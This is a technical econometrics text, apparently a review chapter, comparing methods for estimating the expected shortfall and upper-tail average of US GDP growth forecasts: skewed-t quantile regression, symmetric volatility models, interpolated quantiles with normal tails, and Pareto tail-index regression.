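Software often stores a fitted distribution as a table of values over a finite range. A shortfall computed from the table leaves out growth rates outside that range, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the table runs from −15% to 10%. Under the 2008 curve with three degrees of freedom, growth has a 0.7% chance of falling below −15%, and it averages about −24% when it does. Under the curve with two degrees of freedom, the chance is 1.1% and the average is about −32%.

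If the software counts every outcome below −15% as exactly −15%, the shortfalls become −9.4 and −10.2 instead of −10.6 and −13.9 (own calculations). The gap between them shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.8, so a forecaster who compared the two curves this way would conclude that the choice of $\nu$ hardly matters. The cut-off would even give a finite shortfall for $\nu = 1$. The formula above avoids these problems because it includes the whole tail.

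Growth rates below −15% are rare but possible. US GDP shrank at an annualised rate of 37.4% in the second quarter of 2020.

### How the two tails move over time

Between the 2006 and 2008 forecasts in the table, with $\nu$ free, the shortfall drops by 10.8 points and the longrise by 1.3. Adrian and colleagues also find, over the whole sample and at both horizons, that the shortfall and the longrise tend to move in the same direction, but the shortfall is much more volatile and falls sharply when financial conditions tighten.

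They report a second pair of risk measures, upside and downside entropy. Downside entropy is

$$-\int_{-\infty}^{\text{median}} \big(\log g(y) - \log f(y)\big)\, f(y)\,dy,$$

where $f$ is now the forecast density and $g$ is the density that the same method gives without any predictors. It is high when the forecast puts more probability on very low growth than the long-run distribution does. The phrase "total probability mass", which the paper wrongly applies to the shortfall, fits this measure better. Downside entropy and the shortfall can disagree. If growth is always skewed to the downside, the shortfall is severe but downside entropy is low, because the forecast looks like the long-run distribution.

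To test whether a forecaster could have seen these risks at the time, Adrian and colleagues repeat the estimation using only the data up to each forecast date. The first sample ends in 1992, and they add one quarter at a time until 2015. The 5, 50 and 95% quantiles are almost identical to those from the full sample, even though the early samples contain nothing like the 2008 crisis. This supports the claim that the lower tail moves more than the upper one. But the test uses revised GDP figures, which forecasters did not have at the time, and it compares quantiles and downside entropy, not shortfall and longrise.

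They also check how often growth fell below each forecast quantile. The frequencies are within the range expected by chance for the lower quantiles, but not in the middle of the distribution.

### Symmetric forecasts that give the same pattern

Adrian and colleagues interpret the moving lower tail partly as a change in the shape of the forecast distribution, which is left-skewed in recessions and closer to symmetric in expansions. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, show that shortfall can be volatile and longrise steady without any skewness in the forecasts.

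They use a simple example. In one period the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As a recession starts, the mean drops to −2 and the standard deviation rises to 2. Although both forecasts are symmetric, the 5% quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. Similarly, the 5% shortfall falls from −2.06 to −6.13, while the longrise rises only from 2.06 to 2.13.

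This holds more generally. For a symmetric forecast with mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ and a fixed shape, the shortfall is $m_t - c\,s_t$ and the longrise is $m_t + c\,s_t$, where $c$ is 2.063 for a normal distribution and a 5% tail. Subtracting the variances over time gives

$$\text{Var}(SF_t) - \text{Var}(LR_t) = -4c\,\text{Cov}(m_t, s_t).$$

So the shortfall is more volatile than the longrise exactly when the mean and the standard deviation tend to move in opposite directions. If $m_t$ and $c\,s_t$ have equal variance, a correlation of only −0.49 makes the shortfall 1.7 times as volatile as the longrise.

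The original study already contains a model of this kind. As a robustness check, Adrian and colleagues estimate

$$y_{t+1} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_t + \sigma_t\varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \ln \sigma_t^2 = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is standard normal and $x_t$ stands for economic and financial conditions. It gives much the same picture as the quantile regressions, with a lower tail that moves and an upper tail that stays put. They write that it reproduces the "strongly skewed conditional GDP distribution", but each quarter's forecast in this model is normal and therefore symmetric. The skewness appears only when growth rates from all quarters are pooled, because the quarters with low expected growth are also the ones with the widest spread.

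Adrian and colleagues take the result to show that their findings do not depend on quantile regression or skewed forecasts. The quantile method has slightly better out-of-sample density scores than the normal model, though, which is some evidence in its favour.

### Which explanation the data support

Carriero and colleagues test the symmetric explanation with a Bayesian vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several variables jointly from their past values. The five variables are GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the NFCI. The variance of each variable's shocks drifts over time, and the one-quarter-ahead forecasts are symmetric by construction. The estimated volatility of GDP growth has a correlation of −0.26 with growth, which the model does not impose.

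They compare this model with the method of Adrian and colleagues. The table shows the standard deviation of the 5% shortfall divided by that of the longrise. A ratio above 1 means the shortfall is more volatile.

| Forecasts | Quantile regression and skewed t | Symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample estimates, four quarters ahead | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Out-of-sample, four quarters ahead | 1.4 | 0.8 |
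| Out-of-sample, one quarter ahead | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With full-sample estimates, the symmetric model matches the skewed-t method almost exactly. In the out-of-sample forecasts for 1985 to 2019, the asymmetry mostly disappears, and shortfall is still more volatile than longrise only with the skewed-t method at four quarters. This period leaves out the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, when the full-sample shortfall fell sharply, which makes the original finding harder to reproduce. Still, the evidence that longrise is steadier than shortfall is much weaker for real-time forecasts than the full-sample charts suggest.

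The models are about equally accurate in the lower tail. From 1985 to 2019, the symmetric model's average check loss for the 5% quantile was 13.5% higher than quantile regression's one quarter ahead and 1.6% higher four quarters ahead, but neither difference is statistically significant. For the 95% quantile, its loss was 9% lower one quarter ahead and 12% lower four quarters ahead, and both differences are significant.

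Equal accuracy does not show that growth forecasts should be symmetric, and Carriero and colleagues say they do not claim this. They also estimate a model in which a shock to volatility directly raises or lowers the variables, so its forecasts can be skewed. A test rejects symmetry for GDP growth in 7% of the one-quarter forecasts, close to the 5% expected by chance, and in 19% of the four-quarter forecasts. For the NFCI, it rejects symmetry in at least 90% of the forecasts. The model can therefore capture strong skewness, but its growth forecasts show little, at least one quarter ahead.

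The fitted curves in the earlier table lean to one side. In a symmetric distribution, the midpoint between the 5% and 95% quantiles equals the midpoint between the 25% and 75% quantiles. In the 2008 forecast with $\nu$ free, these midpoints are −0.4 and 0.5, so the curve leans left. In 2006 they are 4.1 and 3.8, so it leans slightly right. It is unclear whether a sample of this size can distinguish such differences from noise. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in an earlier draft with the same title, found that skewness estimates for output growth were often large but seldom statistically significant.

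Other researchers do find skewness that changes over time. *Modeling and forecasting macroeconomic downside risk* (2023) uses a skewed t-distribution whose location, scale and asymmetry all vary, and reports significant movement in the skewness of growth forecasts, although the data do not support skewness in the pooled distribution. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023) use a less parametric method in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions* and find forecasts with several peaks rather than a consistent skew.

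A volatile shortfall and a steady longrise show that expected growth and its spread move in opposite directions, but not that any single forecast is skewed. They also don't show that tight financial conditions cause the risk. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that the NFCI might only be an early signal of shocks that would have hit the economy anyway.

For someone who only wants to know how severe the lower tail is, the choice between the two explanations matters less than having a method that still works in extreme conditions. The pandemic exposed a weakness of the four-quantile approach. In their real-time exercise, Carriero and colleagues find that the one-quarter quantile regressions for the fourth quarter of 2020 put the 5% quantile at 13.5% and the 95% quantile at −2.1%. No skewed t-distribution can come close to both quantiles when they cross this far. Carriero and colleagues report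 only the tail quantiles for the pandemic period. The symmetric model's quantiles for the same quarter are −20.0% and 23.4%, which describe a possible distribution, although a very wide one.

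## Straight lines between quantiles and normal tails: Mitchell, Poon and Zhu

Adrian and colleagues fit one skewed t to the whole distribution, so a parameter that controls the tails also has to suit the middle. Mitchell and colleagues (*Journal of Applied Econometrics*, 2024) keep the same quantile regressions for US growth but drop the skewed t. They use the fitted quantiles to determine the middle of the distribution and make a separate assumption for each tail.

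### The algorithm

1. Fit quantile regressions on a grid of levels, usually the 19 levels 5%, 10%, …, 95%, and sort the fitted values if they cross.
2. Spread the probability evenly between each pair of neighbours. If the 5% quantile is −6 and the 10% quantile is −4, every value between −6 and −4 is equally likely, and the whole interval has a probability of 5%.
3. Below the lowest quantile, use the lower tail of the normal distribution that passes through the two lowest quantiles. Above the highest quantile, use a second normal distribution that passes through the two highest.
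4. Draw a large number of values (20,000 in the basic version), with each interval and each tail getting its share. The average of the lowest 5% of draws is the expected shortfall, and the average of the highest 5% is the longrise.

Spreading probability evenly makes the quantile function a straight line between fitted levels, so inside the grid this is the trapezoid rule. The density in each interval is the probability divided by the distance between the two quantiles:

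$$f(y) = \frac{\tau_{j+1}-\tau_j}{Q(\tau_{j+1})-Q(\tau_j)}.$$

It is therefore high where fitted quantiles lie close together, and it can have several peaks.

### Placing equal weight on the fitted quantiles

An older, simpler method treats the fitted quantiles as a sample from the forecast distribution. Mitchell and colleagues attribute it to Korobilis (2017), *Quantile regression forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty*, which stacks simulated values of the fitted quantiles and smooths them into a density.

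This leaves the distribution with almost no tail. Each of the 19 equally weighted quantiles has a weight of just over 5%, so the worst 5% consists entirely of the 5% quantile. Before smoothing, the estimated shortfall is therefore $Q(5\%)$, which understates the magnitude of the true shortfall by 20% for a normal distribution and by 39% for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (own calculations).

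Adding levels without extending the grid makes the estimate worse. An earlier version, *Quantile forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty* (2015), uses 91 levels from 5% to 95% and deliberately leaves out the outer 5% of each tail. Each quantile has a weight of 1.1%, so the expected shortfall at 5% is estimated as an average of the quantiles from 5% to 9%. For a standard normal distribution this gives −1.50, which is less extreme than the 5% quantile of −1.645.

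Korobilis's method still forecasts inflation well overall. In the 2015 version, its average predictive likelihood one month ahead (the forecast density at the actual outcome) was 0.1425, compared with 0.1259 for the best ordinary regression. So a forecast can fit well overall while its expected shortfall is badly wrong.

### What the normal tail implies for the shortfall

Suppose the grid starts at 5% and the next level is 10%. The standard normal quantiles at these levels are −1.645 and −1.282, so the normal distribution through the two fitted quantiles has standard deviation and mean

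$$\sigma = \frac{Q(10\%) - Q(5\%)}{0.363}, \qquad \mu = Q(5\%) + 1.645\,\sigma.$$

*Foundation Model Forecasts*, a 2025 paper on converting one type of forecast into another, gives the same solution for any two levels. The lowest 5% of a normal distribution averages $\mu - 2.063\,\sigma$. Substituting gives

$$SF(5\%) = Q(5\%) - 0.418\,\sigma = Q(5\%) - 1.15\,\big[Q(10\%) - Q(5\%)\big].$$

The draws are therefore unnecessary for the shortfall, and they add a little noise. The longrise is $Q(95\%) + 1.15\,[Q(95\%) - Q(90\%)]$.

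The formula equals $2.15\,Q(5\%) - 1.15\,Q(10\%)$. If the 5% quantile is half a point too low and the 10% quantile is right, the shortfall is about 1.1 points too low. The two quantiles usually err in the same direction, which cancels part of the error. For normally distributed outcomes and no predictors, the shortfall's standard error is 1.65 times that of the 5% quantile (own calculation). With 170 quarters and a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard errors are about 0.8 points for the shortfall and 0.5 for the quantile.

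The rule is exact if the lower tail is normal. With the exact quantiles of the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, −2.353 and −1.638, it gives

$$-2.353 - 1.15 \times 0.716 \approx -3.18,$$

when the true shortfall is −3.87, so the estimate is 18% too mild. With five degrees of freedom the estimate is 9% too mild.

Other tail assumptions lead to the same formula with a different multiplier in place of 1.15. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) also uses straight lines between quantiles, on a grid of 99 levels for inflation, but extends the last segment in a straight line beyond the grid. The multiplier is then 0.5, and outcomes below a finite bound have zero forecast probability.

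The table applies several assumptions to two pairs of exact quantiles at 5% and 10%. The first pair comes from the t-distribution, and the second from the skewed t-curve with three degrees of freedom that Adrian and colleagues fitted for the fourth quarter of 2008. The quantiles of the skewed curve are −5.9 and −3.7.

**5% shortfall from quantiles at 5% and 10% (own calculations)**

| Assumption below the 5% quantile | Multiplier | t-distribution (true value −3.87) | 2008 curve (true value −10.6) |
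|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on 19 quantiles | 0 | −2.35 | −5.9 |
| Last straight line continued | 0.5 | −2.71 | −6.9 |
| Normal | 1.15 | −3.18 | −8.3 |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 2.12 | −3.87 | −10.4 |
| t, two degrees of freedom | 3.14 | −4.60 | −12.6 |

All five assumptions are compatible with the same two fitted quantiles, but the shortfalls they give for 2008 differ by up to almost 7 points. For extreme quantiles, *Foundation Model Forecasts* recommends retraining the model at those levels instead of extrapolating.

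Mitchell and colleagues also try a grid of 99 levels that starts at 1%, which shrinks the extrapolated region to a fifth of the 5% tail. With exact quantiles from the t-distribution, the same method then gives −3.67, only 5% too mild. But the GDP sample is too short to estimate a 1% quantile reliably.

### Simulations with 4, 19 and 99 levels

Mitchell and colleagues test their method on samples of 100 and 1,000 observations from five known distributions. Three have a single peak: a normal, a left-skewed t with ten degrees of freedom, and a right-skewed t with five. The other two are a mixture of two normals and a mixture of three. There are no predictors, so the regressions estimate ordinary sample quantiles.

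They measure overall fit by the Kullback-Leibler distance, the average loss in log score from using the fitted density instead of the true one. It is zero for a perfect fit. The table shows the results with 100 observations.

| True distribution | Even spreading, 4 levels | Even spreading, 19 levels | Even spreading, 99 levels | Equal weights, 19 levels | Skewed t, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
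| Normal | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Skewed left | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Skewed right, heavy tails | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Three peaks | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The skewed t has only one peak, so it cannot fit distributions with several, however large the sample. The even-spreading method fits them well. For distributions with one peak, equal weights fit slightly better than even spreading in samples of 100, although the paper describes even spreading as consistently the best.

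Mitchell and colleagues explain the choice of 19 levels as a compromise. Too few levels would not capture the shape of the distribution, but using many requires regressions far out in the tails, where there is little data, and noise in those estimates carries over to the density.

The results support the second half of this argument only for the small samples. With 1,000 observations, the distances for 19 and 99 levels are almost identical, and 99 levels estimate the variance of the skewed distributions more accurately.

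The distance of 0.30 that the paper reports for four levels, even with 1,000 observations, is harder to explain. Applying the algorithm as described to the exact quantiles of a normal distribution at 5, 25, 75 and 95% gives a distance of only 0.02 (own calculation). The four-level grid is the only one with uneven spacing, so the simulation may have taken the wrong numbers of draws from its intervals. Taking equal numbers from the three gaps and two tails would give a distance of 0.34. Four levels are probably too few, but the simulation seems to exaggerate how badly they do.

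The simulations measure the accuracy of the first four moments and the overall fit, not of shortfall or longrise, so the best indirect evidence about the tails is the variance in the heavy-tailed case. With 19 levels and normal tails, the mean squared error of the variance is 0.12 with 100 observations and 0.10 with 1,000. Sampling noise should shrink much more than that, so most of the error probably comes from the normal tails. With 99 levels, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.02 over the same increase in sample size. The skewed t does well with 1,000 observations, with an error of 0.03, but in some samples of 100 its estimated degrees of freedom are so low that the variance is infinite.

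### Shortfall and longrise of US growth

Mitchell and colleagues then use Adrian and colleagues' GDP data, sample period and predictors, but fit 19 quantiles instead of four. The resulting 5% shortfall and longrise track those from the skewed t very closely from 1973 to 2015, both one quarter and one year ahead. Shortfall is again much more volatile than longrise.

This agreement supports the timing and direction of the movements, but not the level of either shortfall. The two methods use the same data, the same predictors and the same regression at the 5% level, and each extrapolates from there. Most of the movement in the shortfall comes from that shared quantile. Between the 2006 and 2008 forecasts discussed earlier, the skewed-t shortfall fell by 10.8 points, of which the 5% quantile accounted for 6.7. Any method that starts at the same 5% quantile and subtracts something related to the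 spread will produce a similar chart.

Testing the level of expected shortfall under the two tail assumptions would require comparing the estimates with outcomes below the 5% quantile, and the sample has only eight or nine of those. The two methods' charts would still match if both understated the shortfall by 3 points in every crisis.

The agreement also depends on a shortcut in the software. For the GDP comparison, Mitchell and colleagues use the original replication code for the skewed t, which evaluates the density only between −15% and 10% growth. They report that the higher moments are far more extreme without this cut-off. In some quarters the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is in the thousands, compared with less than 20 with the cut-off. In the 2008 example, the cut-off moved the skewed-t shortfall from −10.6 to −9.4. The normal rule gives −8.3, so the cut-off roughly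 halves the difference between the methods.

The two methods still differ somewhat in the published charts. Mitchell and colleagues note that the shortfall and longrise are more volatile with the skewed t than with their method, as one would expect if the skewed t has heavier tails.

### Densities with several peaks

The two methods differ more in the shape of the distribution they produce. In the one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2008, even spreading gives densities with more than one peak, while the skewed t has a single peak and a long left tail. A test rejects a single peak much more often when the regressions include the NFCI than when they use only past growth, and the rejections cluster in recessions. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the main feature of growth forecasts in bad times is multiple peaks rather than asymmetry.

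Noise can create peaks by making individual intervals look much denser or thinner than they should. If growth were normal with a standard deviation of 3 points, neighbouring quantiles near the median would be about 0.38 points apart, and with 170 quarters the standard error of that distance would be about 0.13 (own calculation).

To check this, Mitchell and colleagues run the same test on simulated samples from the three single-peaked distributions. With 19 levels, the test wrongly finds several peaks in 30 to 34% of samples of 25 observations, 8 to 12% of samples of 50, and none of the samples of 250.

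The GDP sample looks large enough by this standard, but the simulations have no predictors. Fitted quantiles are noisier when the NFCI is far from its average, as it tends to be in recessions. By the earlier formula, 170 quarters give only as much precision as about 17 observations when the NFCI is three standard deviations from its mean, and false peaks are common in samples of that size.

Other evidence makes the peaks more credible. In a later paper that uses kernel estimators instead of quantile regression, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone also found them when financial conditions were tight. Combined density forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters had several peaks around turning points such as the Great Recession. However, the peaks are less pronounced in out-of-sample forecasts, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that the choice of predictors may partly explain them.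 When they replace the NFCI with a global and a financial factor, the forecasts become more accurate and perhaps slightly more symmetric in recessions, although several peaks remain.

Any peaks that the method finds don't directly affect the 5% shortfall, because they lie between the 5% and 95% quantiles. The method always gives the outer 5% on each side a normal shape, so if a deep recession formed a separate cluster of outcomes with a probability of 3%, the method would replace it with a smooth tail.

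### Extreme-value and t tails

Mitchell and colleagues repeat their exercise with two other distributions in the tails and report that the results are robust. The first is the Gumbel distribution, which is common in the statistics of extremes. They fit it through the two outermost quantiles, as they do the normal.

The Gumbel distribution is a weak test for the lower tail because, in the form that they use, its lower tail is thinner than the normal's. The multiplier in the shortfall formula becomes 1.00 instead of 1.15, which makes the shortfall even milder than under the normal (own calculation). In the upper tail the multiplier is 1.41, which raises the longrise. Similar results for the Gumbel and the normal therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if bad outcomes had a heavy tail.

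The second alternative, a t-distribution, does allow for one. It has three parameters, so Mitchell and colleagues fit it through the three outermost quantiles on each side. The degrees of freedom then depend on the ratio

$$\frac{Q(10\%) - Q(5\%)}{Q(15\%) - Q(10\%)},$$

which is 1.48 for the normal, 1.58 for ten degrees of freedom, 1.85 for three and 2.07 for two (own calculations). The shortfall thus depends heavily on small differences between noisy quantiles. No t-distribution fits if the ratio is below 1.48, which would happen in roughly half of all large samples if growth were normal.

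Mitchell and colleagues describe the forecasts with t tails as little different, apart from some extra "wiggles" far out in the tails. In the 2023 version of the paper, however, t tails give a much worse average log score for one-quarter-ahead forecasts, at −3.29 compared with about −2.47 for normal tails and −2.44 for the Gumbel (higher is better). The gap is smaller one year ahead, at −2.22 against about −2.05. The choice of tail therefore matters for a score that is sensitive to extreme outcomes, but these results do not show that growth has thin tails, since the three-quantile fit may be too unstable.

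### Forecasts from 1993 to 2015

The out-of-sample test follows the expanding-sample exercise of Adrian and colleagues. It covers both the basic method and a Bayesian version whose prior pulls the coefficients towards zero, which often helps when data are scarce.

The table compares three methods with the skewed t on two scores. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, so a ratio below 1 means the method forecasts better than the skewed t. For the log score, a positive difference means the same.

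| Method | CRPS ratio, one quarter | CRPS ratio, one year | Log score difference, one quarter | Log score difference, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spreading | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Even spreading, Bayesian with shrinkage | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equal weights, Bayesian | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −1.27 |

The CRPS hardly distinguishes between the methods. Even equal weights, with almost no tails, do as well as the rest. The log score penalises equal weights heavily because it depends on the density at the actual outcome, and in the financial crisis growth fell to levels that they had given almost no probability. Mitchell and colleagues prefer the CRPS because a few quarters dominate the log score, but those quarters are the relevant ones for judging a shortfall. They also report that the differences in average scores between the methods are not statistically significant.

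Scores that give more weight to the lower tail don't clearly favor the skewed t or even spreading either. The left-weighted CRPS is 0.39 for both one quarter ahead and 0.31 for both one year ahead. Some versions of this score leave out the extrapolated region. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) calculates its version from quantiles between 5% and 95%, so two forecasts with the same fitted quantiles but very different shortfalls would get the same score.

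A calibration test gives a clearer and less favourable result. For each quarter, it takes the probability the forecast gave to growth at or below the actual value. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test rejects the skewed t over the whole distribution at both horizons. When Mitchell and colleagues apply it only to the lowest 25% of the distribution, it rejects the skewed t, basic even spreading and the Bayesian version at both horizons, with p-values of 0.02 or less.

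So in real time, none of the three methods got the lower quarter of the distribution right, even before any extrapolation below 5%. Only four or five of the 92 quarters in the evaluation period should have outcomes below a correct 5% quantile. That is too few to tell whether those outcomes are on average 1.15 or 2.12 times the neighbouring gap below the quantile.

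## A Pareto tail that varies with conditions: Adrian, Sasaki and Wang

If too few quarters fall below the 5% quantile to show how heavy the tail is, a forecaster can start the tail at a less extreme quantile so that it includes more quarters. Adrian, who co-wrote *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), did this with Sasaki and Wang in a 2025 paper that they have since revised. They argue that the 2019 method is internally inconsistent in the tails, and they propose a replacement in which the heaviness of the tail changes with economic conditions.

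### What a Pareto tail implies

Let $D$ be the distance by which growth falls below its median, and let $w$ be a threshold. The lower tail is Pareto beyond $w$ if

$$P(D > y \mid D > w) = \left(\frac{w}{y}\right)^{v}, \qquad y \ge w,$$

where $v$ is the tail index. With $w = 4$ points and $v = 3$, an eighth of the quarters beyond the threshold are more than 8 points below the median, and one in 64 is more than 16 points below.

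As in the bottom strip of the quantile grid, the average distance beyond any point $q$ in such a tail is a fixed multiple of $q$:

$$E[D \mid D > q] = \frac{v}{v-1}\,q \qquad (v > 1).$$

If the 5% quantile lies in the Pareto region, the 5% shortfall is 1.5 times as far from the median as the quantile is when $v = 3$, and twice as far when $v = 2$. Most heavy-tailed distributions, including the t-distribution, have Pareto tails only approximately, and the approximation improves further into the tail.

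### Two propositions about the 2019 method

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang first prove that if the conditional quantiles are linear in the predictors throughout the tail and the forecast distribution is a skewed t, then its tail index cannot vary with the predictors.

For example, suppose a predictor $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and the low quantiles are $-\tau^{-1/4}$ at $x = 0$ (tail index 4) and $-\tau^{-1/2}$ at $x = 1$ (tail index 2). Because quantiles are linear in $x$, the quantile at $x = 0.5$ is the average of the two, which are −10 and −100 at the 0.01% level. Further out, the heavier tail dominates, so the tail index is 2 at every $x$ above 0 and cannot move gradually from 4 to 2.

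The theory of extreme regression quantiles explicitly assumes the same restriction. In the models that *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) reviews, the outcome minus a linear function of the predictors has a Pareto-type tail with a single index, and conditions change only the scale of the tail.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang's conclusion that the 2019 method necessarily imposes a constant tail index is too strong, because the method fits no quantile below 5% and lets the degrees of freedom change each quarter. The proposition shows that a changing tail index is incompatible with linear quantiles at every level. It does not impose this restriction at the 5% level, where both terms in the example still matter and the curve at $x = 0.5$ has a local tail index of about 2.4 (own calculation).

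The second proposition concerns the longrise. For a skewed t with $v > 1$,

$$\frac{LR(\pi \mid x)}{Q(1-\pi \mid x)} \to \frac{v(x)}{v(x)-1} \quad \text{as } \pi \to 0.$$

If the index is also constant, then for very small tail levels the longrise is a fixed multiple of the high quantile, and the shortfall is a fixed multiple of the low one. The tail average would then move in exact proportion to growth-at-risk and add no information about how risk changes over time.

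### The fixed multiple at the 5% level

The proposition is about a limit, and the 5% level is some way from it. The table applies the multiple of 1.5 to exact quantiles of the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

**Shortfall of a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (own calculations)**

| Tail level | Quantile | 1.5 times the quantile | True shortfall | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
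| 5% | −2.35 | −3.53 | −3.87 | 1.65 |
| 1% | −4.54 | −6.81 | −7.00 | 1.54 |
| 0.1% | −10.21 | −15.32 | −15.41 | 1.51 |

At the 5% level, the multiple understates the severity of the shortfall by 9%. The error falls below 1% only at a tail level too extreme to estimate from quarterly data.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Adding 3 to every outcome, so that growth is centred on 3%, moves the 5% quantile to 0.65 and the true shortfall to −0.87. But 1.5 times the quantile is 0.97, which is above the quantile and so can't be the average of the outcomes below it. The shift doesn't matter in the limit, because the quantile becomes so large in magnitude that 3 points are negligible.

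The curves from the 2019 method confirm that the ratio of shortfall to quantile is not fixed at the 5% level. In the 2008 forecast, which has three degrees of freedom, the shortfall of −10.6 is 1.8 times the quantile. In the 2006 forecast, which has 30, the shortfall is 0.2 and the quantile is 0.8. Farther into the tail, these ratios approach 1.5 and 1.03. The second proposition is therefore a weak objection to the published 5% shortfalls, but it explains why the new estimator measures growth from its median.

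### Earlier extreme-value estimators

Researchers in finance had combined Pareto tails with changing conditions well before this. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero, 2016) extends a method that McNeil and Frey devised for financial returns. It estimates the mean and variance of the return as smooth functions of the predictors and uses them to rescale past returns into one sample of shocks, as in filtered historical simulation. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in that sample.

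Their shortfall formula for the shocks is $q/(1+k)$, where $q$ is the extreme quantile and $k = -1/v$, so shortfall is again $v/(v-1)$ times the quantile. The shocks have mean zero, so the location of zero is less of a problem. But all conditions share one tail index, so bad times widen the distribution of returns without changing how heavy its tail is.

The generalised Pareto distribution also has a scale parameter $\sigma$. *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (2022) describes a version in which both the shape $\xi = 1/v$ and the scale can depend on the predictors. For an extreme quantile at distance $q$, beyond the threshold $w$, the average distance is

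$$\frac{q + \sigma - \xi w}{1-\xi}.$$

The shortfall from this formula does not depend on where zero is placed, and the formula reduces to $v/(v-1)$ times $q$ when $\sigma = \xi w$. But it requires estimating one more quantity from the same few extreme observations.

### The new estimator

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang use the simpler Pareto form and let its index vary. For the lower tail, the steps are:

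1. Subtract the sample median $m$ from growth and choose a threshold at distance $w$ below it. The simple choice is the 10% sample quantile. The revised paper recommends a rule that picks the threshold from the data, although the simulated results are broadly similar.
2. Using only the quarters beyond the threshold, estimate a tail index that depends on the predictors, $v(x) = \exp(x'\beta)$. The exponential keeps the index positive.
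3. Estimate $p(x)$, the probability that growth falls beyond the threshold given $x$. A kernel estimator does this by taking the share of past quarters beyond the threshold, with more weight on quarters whose predictors were close to $x$.
4. Compute the extreme quantile: $\;\hat Q(\tau \mid x) = m - w\left(\dfrac{p(x)}{\tau}\right)^{1/v(x)}.$
5. Compute the shortfall: $\;\widehat{SF}(\pi \mid x) = m - \dfrac{v(x)}{v(x)-1}\,\big(m - \hat Q(\pi \mid x)\big).$

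For the longrise, the threshold is the 90% sample quantile, distances are measured upwards from the median, and the minus signs after $m$ become plus signs.

The regression in the second step goes back to Wang and Tsai, who in 2009 proposed choosing $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{D_t > w}\big[\exp(x_t'\beta)\,\log(D_t/w) - x_t'\beta\big].$$

*High-Dimensional Tail Index Regression* (2024) notes that if the tail is exactly Pareto, the average of $\log(D/w)$ beyond the threshold is $1/v(x)$, so large relative excesses indicate a low index. Without predictors, the estimate of the index is one divided by the average log excess, which is Hill's (1975) estimator. *A simple but powerful tail index regression* (2024) shows that least squares can also estimate the index.

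Suppose median growth is 3% and the 10% quantile is −1%, so that $w = 4$. The remaining inputs in the table are invented.

| | Average financial conditions | Tight financial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index $v(x)$ | 4 | 3 |
| Probability beyond the threshold $p(x)$ | 8% | 25% |
| Distance of the 5% quantile | $4 \times (8/5)^{1/4} = 4.5$ | $4 \times (25/5)^{1/3} = 6.8$ |
| 5% quantile | −1.5 | −3.8 |
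| Distance of the shortfall | $\tfrac43 \times 4.5 = 6.0$ | $\tfrac32 \times 6.8 = 10.3$ |
| **5% shortfall** | **−3.0** | **−7.3** |

If the tail index had stayed at 4 under tight conditions, the shortfall would have been −5.0. So about 2 points of the 4.3-point fall come from the higher chance of crossing the threshold, and about 2.3 from the heavier tail.

The formula becomes doubtful in very calm periods. If $p(x)$ is 2%, the 5% quantile lies closer to the median than the threshold does, outside the range where the Pareto curve is fitted.

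### The error that remains with exact inputs

Giving the estimator an unlimited sample, with no predictors and a threshold at the 10% quantile, isolates the error of the Pareto approximation itself.

**Pareto tail from the 10% quantile, 5% tail level (own calculations)**

| Distribution | Fitted tail index | Estimated quantile (true) | Estimated shortfall (true) | Error of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
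| Normal | 3.4 | −1.57 (−1.64) | −2.21 (−2.06) | 7% too severe |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 2.1 | −2.27 (−2.35) | −4.27 (−3.87) | 10% too severe |

The quantile is slightly too mild and the shortfall is too severe. Between the 10% and 1% levels, both distributions thin out more slowly than they do further out. The regression fits its tail index to this range, giving 2.1 for a t-distribution whose true index is 3, and the formula then extends that heavier tail indefinitely. The normal-tail rule of Mitchell and colleagues is exact for the normal and 18% too mild for the t. A forecaster who fears missing a heavy tail may prefer an error on the severe side.

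Moving the threshold out to the 5% quantile reduces the error for the t-distribution to about 3%, but halves the number of observations available to the regression.

### Simulations based on US growth

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang compare the new estimator with the 2019 method on simulated data, for horizons of one quarter and one year. They draw predictors that resemble US growth and financial conditions, then draw future growth from a skewed t distribution whose four parameters depend on the predictors. They obtain the parameter equations by fitting this model to the 2019 study's data. The samples have 250, 500 or 750 observations, and each design is repeated 2,500 times.

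The new estimator is clearly better for the 5% longrise. One quarter ahead, it is nearly unbiased, while the 2019 method's estimates are substantially too low. The middle half of the 2019 method's estimates excludes the true value at every sample size and both horizons.

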